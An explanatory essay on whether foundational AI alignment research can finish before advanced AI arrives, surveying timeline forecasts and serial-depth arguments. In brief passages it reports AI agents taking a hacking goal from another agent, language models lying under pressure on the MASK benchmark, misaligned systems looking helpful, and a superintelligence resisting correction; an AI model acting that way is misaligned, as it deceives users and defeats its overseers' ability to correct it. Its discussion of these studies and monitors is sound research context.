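# Timescale pressure in AI safety research: why technical progress may come too late

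## The worry in outline and the terms it uses

Timescale pressure in AI safety research is the mismatch between how long some of that research takes and how soon advanced artificial intelligence may arrive. AI safety research aims to keep AI from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers are seeking a basic theory of intelligent systems, which could take decades. Yet many people who build AI or forecast its progress think machines able to match skilled people at nearly all intellectual work may be only a few years away. If both estimates are right, those machines will be built before the theory is ready.

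The worry already affects what large developers study. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind weighed approaches that promise strong theoretical guarantees against rougher ones that would be available sooner. They were unsure whether the theoretical approaches would be ready in time. Their plan therefore leaves out exploratory work that "could take many years to bear fruit", although they grant that such work might make AI safer in the end.

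### Foundational and near-term research

Foundational research is work towards a basic theory of intelligent systems and their goals. Nobody expects to use it until much of it is done. One of its questions is what it means for a system to have a goal. People already talk as if AI systems have goals. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) books the wrong flight, its operator asks what it was trying to do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, gives that example and a more serious one. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They got the goal from another AI agent, not from a person. Mathematicians do not yet have a definition precise enough to measure a system's goals and beliefs, or to establish that it has none.

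There are two traditions to start from. Economics and game theory treat an agent as a utility maximiser. It assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), and takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, *P* represents the agent's beliefs about what will follow from each action, and *U* represents its goal, meaning how much it wants each outcome. The other tradition treats an agent as an active predictor, roughly a system that acts to make its own predictions come true.

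In this formula, an error in *P* and an error in *U* can produce the same behaviour but need different repairs. Suppose a customer asks for a Monday flight and the agent books one on Tuesday. The agent could have misread the date, which is an error in *P*, or it could have been looking for the cheapest fare, which is an error in *U*. This ambiguity becomes dangerous with a more capable system, because good behaviour can be weak evidence of good goals. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with the wrong internal objectives may still look competent and helpful because good behaviour happens to serve those objectives.

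Near-term safety research is work on methods that researchers can test on, and apply to, the AI systems of today or the next few years. One good example is a test for lying that *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) describes for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The testers put a model in a situation that rewards a false answer. A prompt may, for example, cast it as the spokesman of a firm with something to hide. They then ask about the same claim three times without that pressure and treat these answers as the model's belief. A second language model works out which position each answer takes. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the test counts it as a lie, while a model that is sincerely mistaken scores as honest but inaccurate. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that the test has more than 1,500 hand-picked examples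 in six categories, including made-up statistics and sticking to an earlier falsehood. Even the leading models of the time readily lied when tested this way.

The test has an obvious flaw, because a model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would pass as honest. Its designers needed some notion of belief and settled for a rough one, which treats whatever a model asserts without pressure as what it believes. A foundational researcher would want to know when those assertions match the model's beliefs. Still, the rough notion was good enough to catch leading models lying in 2025, when no available theory of belief would have worked better.

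Plenty of work falls between these two examples, including attempts to detect goals in present-day models from both their behaviour and their internal workings. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares similarly places much alignment work somewhere between pure theory and plain observation of existing systems. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent years on foundational research and now campaigns for a halt to the race towards superintelligence.

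### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to popularize the second term, with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Andy Fitch quotes Bostrom's working definition in *Letter from Utopia*, and it similarly describes an intellect that greatly exceeds the human one.

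Writers define these terms differently, so two people who give different dates may mean different machines. Shah and colleagues plan for a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In the large surveys they cite, AI researchers answer questions about more capable machines, which can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

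In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. In conversation, people reduce it to a single year, usually the median, by which they think the chance of arrival reaches one half. This leaves out the chance of an earlier arrival, which matters most for planning. For example, Shah and colleagues summarise forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 gave a median of 2052 for AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, and a 15% chance of its arrival by 2036. Two years later her median was 2040, but she also gave a 15% chance of arrival by 2030, just eight years ahead.

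People have short timelines if they put much of their probability on AGI arriving in the next few years. The exact cutoff varies by speaker, and for Shah and colleagues it is the end of this decade.

### The argument

The lead time of a line of research is the time from starting it to producing a usable result.

1. The arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain, and it may be early.
2. Foundational research has a long lead time, and extra staff barely shorten it.
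3. Unfinished foundations help little.
4. If safety measures fail when advanced AI arrives, the failure may be impossible to correct.

Therefore a field that relies on slow research may have nothing ready when it needs it.

This conclusion is about relying on foundational research. Someone can accept it and still think that such research is the best safety work if there is time to finish it, or that some people should do it even if there probably isn't.

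A reader can accept premise 1 without thinking early arrival is likely. Even a 15% chance matters if the loss would be very large. Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about dates, but they find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030 and build their plan around that possibility.

Without premise 2, more money would solve the problem, because ten times as many researchers could finish in a fraction of the time. The premise depends on what researchers in this area call serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another and so can't be divided among more people. Soares thinks theoretical work on minds has a lot of serial depth. Observing how existing models behave has much less, since many people can make observations at once.

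Premise 3 is probably the easiest to challenge. Even an incomplete theory of goals might help engineers identify which of their tests to distrust. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov adds that AI systems may be able to continue theoretical work that people left unfinished, which would make partial progress much more valuable than it looks.

Bostrom gave the starkest version of premise 4. He thought humanity would probably get only one chance, because a superintelligence with hostile goals would stop people from replacing it or changing those goals. If he is wrong, the field could learn from early failures, and a late theory would still be useful.

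Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about correction. They expect no great jumps in general ability so long as the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually. Developers could then try their safety methods on each generation of systems and discover mistaken assumptions. But progress that is gradual relative to those inputs could still be fast in calendar time. They think it plausible that AI systems will take over much of AI research and speed it up sharply, so that several generations might go by in very little time. That pace would suit researchers who can rerun a test within a week far better than those who need ten years to prove a theorem.

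Two imaginary teams illustrate the choice. The theory team wants a full account of what goals are and how to give a chosen goal to any AI system, however capable. It expects to take fifteen years and will have nothing engineers can use until near the end. The safeguard team is building a monitor that catches some, but not all, attempts by AI systems to deceive their users. It expects to finish in two years but cannot promise that the monitor will work on systems much cleverer than those the team has tested.

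If AGI arrives in year five, the monitor will have been running for three years and the theory team will still need another ten. If it arrives in year twenty, the theory will have been complete for five years, and funders who had paid only for the monitor would have reason to regret it. A funder choosing between the teams therefore needs to estimate both when AGI will arrive and how much protection an imperfect monitor gives, and the second may be harder to estimate.

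### "Philosophy with a deadline"

The idea that safety research has limited time owes much to the last chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which opens with a section called "Philosophy with a deadline". The section begins with a colleague's joke that winning the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, proves that the winner could have done something important but did something else.

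The joke rests on an account of what a discovery is worth. On this view, a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been, and its value is whatever the world gains by having the information sooner. If someone else would have proved a theorem ten years later, the first proof gave the world ten extra years of knowing the theorem, which may not be worth much. An intelligence explosion would be a rapid, self-reinforcing rise of machine intelligence far past the human level. The resulting superintelligence would be better than any living thinker at the eternal questions of philosophy and mathematics, so those can wait. But people need to know how to control what a superintelligence does before the explosion happens. This is the control problem, and Bostrom wanted some of the best minds to work on it.

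In *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström expected Bostrom's position to anger his colleagues, but judged it wise and balanced. He quoted a footnote in which Bostrom denies that everyone should abandon pure mathematics and limits the suggestion to some of the best minds, at the margin. He also found a puzzle in Bostrom's practice of valuing a discovery by how much sooner it arrives. Two groups once announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. If the proof would have taken another ten years without them, the two groups together brought it forward by ten years. But neither group alone made it arrive any sooner, because the other had also proved it, so by Bostrom's measure each paper was worthless.

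That is a problem about dividing credit, and it does not remove the deadline. A reader of Häggström's post made the more awkward objection that it is very hard to know when anyone will need a result. Fermat's little theorem dates from the seventeenth century and was not used in cryptography until more than three hundred years later. Häggström answered that researchers must choose under uncertainty whatever they do. The uncertainty is narrower in AI safety, because everyone knows what the result is for and only the date is in doubt.

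Bostrom used the deadline as a reason to do theoretical work on safety. It becomes a reason against relying on such work only if one also claims that the theory cannot be finished in time, and parts of that claim are already in his book. He wanted people to choose "elastic" problems, which can be solved much faster with a little extra effort, and premise 2 is in effect the claim that foundational research is inelastic. He doubted that anyone could settle all the foundational issues in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, before the first self-improving AI, and suggested looking for an indirect way round them. He also thought that a later superintelligence would be safer, partly because research on the control problem would have more time to advance. If the problem proved very difficult, he wrote, significant progress might continue for a century or more.

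In 2014 it did not sound absurd to say that superintelligence might be a century away. Bostrom said only that it was somewhat likely to arrive this century. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought the subject premature. He compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and said that the danger might be hundreds of years away, in an interview reproduced in *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group post on a chapter of Bostrom's book. Researchers at Oxford took the danger much more seriously, but they still thought in terms of decades. Toby Ord, in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, placed most of the risk from AI some 25 to 35 years ahead. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), counted any arrival within two decades as "soon" and wrote that almost everyone thought a later one much more likely.

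## When advanced AI may arrive

By late 2026, many AI forecasters expected advanced AI within years, whereas Bostrom's contemporaries had expected it to take decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a leading company's whole research staff would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Eli Lifland and his colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Eleven months earlier, Lifland's median forecast for an easier milestone had been early 2032.

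The group forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it would more than qualify as AGI.

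The Superhuman AI Researcher matters most for planning safety research because a company that had one could use it to build better AI, after which there might be little time left for safety research.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

Much of this forecasting started from a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The model itself may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

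Horizons have grown exponentially. If the horizon today is $h_0$ and it doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

METR first estimated $d$ at seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put the recent growth rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, once that spending took up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

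The slowdown had not come by November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Forecasts based on this trend are very sensitive to the doubling time $d$. A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach that length in the autumn of 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in the middle of 2030 if each takes the original seven months.

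The starting point is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for a leading model's horizon. The top of that range is almost four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Forecasters also have no agreed horizon at which a model becomes an Automated Coder, so they have to guess one.

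### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, although Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

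In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a mathematical model of AI progress, along with later forecasts than before. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Within about three months both medians had moved earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Some of that change came from data. New models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on the faster trend in task lengths, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The rest was partly judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered this to one year. If task lengths double steadily every four months,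 this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The August 2026 revision hardly moved the dates, but the group had found a yardstick it liked better. This was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolated the uplift minus 1. If uplift is $u_0$ today, an Automated Coder corresponds to $u^*$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

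$$T = d \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, would be 20 at the milestone, and would double every five months. Those numbers put the milestone 21 months away, in the spring of 2028. The target uplift is easier to pin down than a target task length, but the current uplift isn't, because estimates of it depend heavily on what engineers report about their own productivity. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

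### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Less than three months later, the group abandoned those dates, mainly because of one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

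The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is less certain than that interval implies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis. Its estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

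Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

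Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model estimated that they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the company as a whole is moving only twice as fast, either the staff are overestimating or most of their gains are lost elsewhere, for example in waiting for experiments to run.

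Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team did not fully agree. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

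Using METR's central figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a doubling of speed, with 80% of it due to AI, meant an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times (close to 2^0.8). Their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

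- They kept only those runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure. The median was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.
- They extended the recent growth of AI's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. This gave July or September 2027.
- They extended a graph from Anthropic of how much of its research work AI was doing. This gave late 2027.
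- They extended the speed-ups that staff reported for themselves. This gave mid-2028.

After weighing these, every author thought 2027 likely. They also gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The methods draw heavily on data about one company, Anthropic, so a mistake about it would affect most of them at once. The authors published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been so far off.

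### Other forecasts in late 2026

The METR report also changed other people's forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected many of the reactions, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed development down. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

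Alexander's forecast for 2026 was more cautious. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central estimate | Spread or stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No single date | 35–65% before 2028 |
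| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | After 2027 | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None given |
| *METR Time Horizons* | AGI | About early 2029 | None given |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | After 2027 | 25% by 2027 |

These people write about AI all the time, and most have worried about it for years. A fair test of premise 1 requires the views of a wider group and some idea of who has been right before.

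### How earlier forecasts turned out

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

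Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes that survey in a larger scoring of forecasts over eighteen months. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on problems such as AI risk. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

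Many of the comparisons come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Most participants expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

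Todd was on the panel and criticized his own forecasts too. He had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. He was wrong partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one.

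Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which gave a median arrival date of 2052 for advanced AI, rested partly on an estimate that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year. She based that estimate mainly on one paper about a single image-recognition task. The true figure was nearer 200%, according to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

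In January 2026 she made ten more predictions, this time about specific things AI would be able to do by the end of the year. When she scored them in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she found that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. AI was far ahead of her expectations in mathematics but not in practical organisation, and she saw no sign that an AI agent could plan a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish.

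These scores are a good reason to distrust a forecast that puts AGI far off only because its author assumes slow progress. They are weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, because almost everything that Todd and Cotra could score was a benchmark, a sales figure or a clearly defined task. AI could do extremely well on all of those and still be unable to run a research programme. Todd also notes that forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic output by now were right.

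### The case for a later date

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at tasks set by their own staff. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts predict.

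Part of this 33-fold gap comes from METR's use of generally skilled programmers to set its times, since a specialist who knows the job may need only a tenth as long. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. A constant gap would also matter less than its size suggests, because it is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Slower growth would be a more serious problem for forecasts of early arrival, though four months is a short time from which to infer it.

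Companies can also benefit from AI that cannot finish long tasks alone. Anthropic told METR that most of its speed-up came from AI assisting people, and only a little from AI working independently. This is good evidence that research is speeding up now, but weaker evidence that a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist next year, since such a system would by definition have to do the research without human help.

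Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend on other inputs. If the economists are right, the present pace will last only as long as companies can keep increasing their spending this fast, and forecasts that credit most of the acceleration to AI will be too early.

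Another doubt concerns skills that are hard to check. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use for skills such as choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good. METR's November tests included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

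Designing a useful test is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so a complete failure at it in November 2026 is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace the best researchers within a year. People who expect advanced AI soon can reply that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, as Kinniment and colleagues found, and that the gap may close as it did in mathematics.

Slow adoption is a much less relevant objection. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes that the task-length trend is a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Alexander's forecast likewise separates the arrival of AGI from its spread through the economy, and his central scenario allows up to ten years between AGI and AI doing half of all knowledge jobs. Hospitals and law firms may well take that long, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research months before selling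 it. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to delay the date by which safety measures have to work.

Sceptics can also point to dates that forecasters have missed. Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario *AI 2027* was published, and he later moved it back again. According to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo's group estimated at the time that AI was giving software research only 17% of the uplift that *AI 2027* had predicted. Overall progress seemed to be running at 65% of the scenario's speed, mainly because that average included measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

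Other parts of the scenario were too cautious. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. METR's November estimate of AI's contribution to research at Anthropic is also well above what METR had believed in the summer. The scenario's misses show that a forecast of 2027 could easily be a year or two early, but they don't support a date in the 2040s.

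### How far the forecasters disagree

Some of the spread between forecasts comes from differing definitions. Patel's 2030 date for superintelligence is compatible with Lifland's 2027 date for a superhuman researcher, since superintelligence would presumably come later. Forecasts of the same milestone can be very close. Mowshowitz considers a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly less likely than not, while the AI Futures Project considers it somewhat more likely than not.

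Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because both are reacting to the same report and neither has seen most of its evidence. In December 2025 Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was early 2032, but by November 2026 he thought the harder Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027. His forecast moved by more than four years in eleven months, and the largest single cause was one document. It could move back just as easily if new evidence pointed the other way. The far larger group of researchers surveyed in 2024 seems to have done much worse, since its median date for a mathematical breakthrough now looks about 28 years too late.

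Premise 1 requires only that the arrival date is uncertain and may be early, and the sceptics' evidence is compatible with both. If real-world horizons are 33 times shorter than benchmarks imply, as Naam calculates for OpenAI, and double only every seven months, they would match today's benchmark results in about three years. That would move a forecast from 2027 to about 2030. An arrival in the 2040s would require a further setback, such as a long stall in research judgement or a sharp fall in spending. Either could happen, but a planner would be unwise to count on it.

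## Why foundational research takes long and is hard to speed up

If advanced AI arrives in 2030 rather than 2027, safety researchers will have about four years left instead of one. Premise 2 implies that neither is enough for foundational research, which takes a long time and is barely sped up by extra staff. Funders should worry most about how little extra staff help, because they can pay for more researchers but have no way to extend the time available.

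### Serial depth

In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord compared research to building a skyscraper to explain serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another. Builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next, so a second crew can't work ahead on a higher floor. Ord thought that deep and novel research might need a similarly long run of stages. If so, starting early would help, because each extra person who joined near the end would add less than the one before.

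Suppose that a research programme would take its present team twenty years. More people could share out 40% of the work, but the other 60% is a chain of steps that nobody can hurry. With *n* times as many researchers, the programme takes

$$T(n) = 12 + \frac{8}{n}\ \text{years}$$

Doubling the team brings the total down to sixteen years, a team ten times as large still needs almost thirteen, and no amount of hiring brings it under twelve. Computer scientists call the same relationship Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors.

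The formula overstates the benefit of hiring, since it assumes that new people are useful at once and take up none of their colleagues' time. At IBM in the 1960s, Fred Brooks added programmers to an operating system project that was behind schedule, and later concluded that they had delayed it further. *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) made this famous as Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". Newcomers need time to learn the work, and the people who teach them have to stop doing their own. A larger team also has more people to keep informed, and the number of pairs grows from 45 among ten people to 190 among twenty.

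Large studies of software projects have reached different conclusions about whether bigger teams are less productive. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) investigated the disagreement using a very large collection of projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that productivity per member fell as teams grew. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their main analyses with four different software tools and got the same result with each. This finding is weaker than Brooks's law, because a team's total output can still rise as it grows. If doubling a team cuts each member's output by 30%, for example, the team still produces 40% more. Difficult projects may also attract larger teams, which would make size look more harmful than it is.

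Adding researchers can also lead to duplicate work, which is mostly not a problem in software maintenance. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, points out that a factory that doubles all its inputs can make the same goods twice, but two teams that write the same paper add only one paper to the world's knowledge. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that more researchers speed up progress only if they can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. In his view, though, a shortage of research effort has more often been the main obstacle to technological progress, and hardly anyone has measured how well research can be divided.

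Ord, too, had doubts about serial depth, which was the timing consideration he was least certain of in his article. He couldn't say how many years ahead the work would have to start, and the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most. A two-year chain would fit comfortably before 2030, so Premise 2 needs some reason to think that the chain in alignment research is much longer.

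### Soares's argument

Nate Soares argues in *a note about differential technological development* that some alignment research has to be done in sequence, so adding people can't speed it up. He imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can work in parallel on 900 of those years, which divide into five-year pieces. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if the field gets all 900 years of the divisible work in return.

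A common defence of research that makes AI both safer and more capable is that it is good overall if it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares uses the model to argue against this. He thinks the alignment progress is mostly divisible work that a larger field could do later, whereas the research reduces the calendar time available, which cannot be recovered.

Some researchers reply that alignment is hard because there is no advanced AI to study yet. They would develop AI to the brink of danger, then pause to study it. In an imaginary dialogue with them, Soares doubts that the pause would last, because several developers would make the same discoveries at about the same time, secrets would leak, and some people would talk themselves into going ahead. His opponent concedes that there may be few calendar years left by then, but expects many more researchers, since the best minds and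 plenty of money will move to alignment once the danger is visible. Soares thinks this helps only if little of the remaining work has to be done one step after another. Many researchers could learn a great deal by observing the new system, but they could not do in a few months the kind of rethinking that took Einstein years before he arrived at general relativity.

Soares also thinks that fields often advance by generations. One generation builds technical tools around concepts that are slightly wrong, and the next learns those tools while still young enough to find better concepts. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, and he considers even the 25 years in his model optimistic.

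A few famous cases are weak evidence for a general rule. One commenter noted that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics or theory, and argued that engineering work can be divided among many people, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Someone replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once someone works that out. This is a fair answer about the theory Soares wants, but it applies much less to near-term safety research such as building monitors, which is already engineering.

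Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013) that building safe AI would need more mathematics and insight than building unsafe AI, which people could cobble together from many pieces, so extra money and computing power would speed up unsafe AI more. He wished for a world in which the deadline was 2055 instead of 2035. One reader thought he exaggerated the difference, since institutions such as peer review already help mathematicians divide work that looks sequential.

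Some theoretical safety work can be split among many researchers. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, starts by sketching the argument a developer would need to show that an AI system is safe. It then looks for gaps in the sketch and turns them into separate problems for specialists, for example in complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. The team's first sketch concerns debate, a way of training AI systems through a game that honest answers are supposed to win. In 2025 the team judged that most of the open questions it had found did not depend on one another, and that there were already enough problems for ten times as many alignment theorists.

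So premise 2 is false of some theoretical work. But the team could break debate into parts because someone had already invented it, and finding a good framework is the stage Soares expects to be slow. It is also unclear whether debate will work, because in some debate games arguing honestly can require far more computation than arguing deceptively. If nobody can fix that, the answers to many of the smaller questions will be less useful, although some would also help with other methods.

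### How long research has taken

Mathematics has the best records of how long hard theoretical problems take. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes a study by AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. In 2014, its staff collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and settled each one. They updated the list in 2020.

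Counting only settled conjectures would make mathematics look too fast, because the hardest problems would be missing. AI Impacts avoided this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimates the share of conjectures still open after *t* years as

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of conjectures that were at age $t_i$ when mathematicians settled them, and $n_i$ is the number known to have been open just before that age. A conjecture that is still open counts towards $n_i$ only up to its present age.

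The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. On that curve, mathematicians settle roughly 6% of notable conjectures within ten years and 11% within twenty. An exponential curve also implies that a conjecture open for fifty years is no more likely to be settled next year than a new one.

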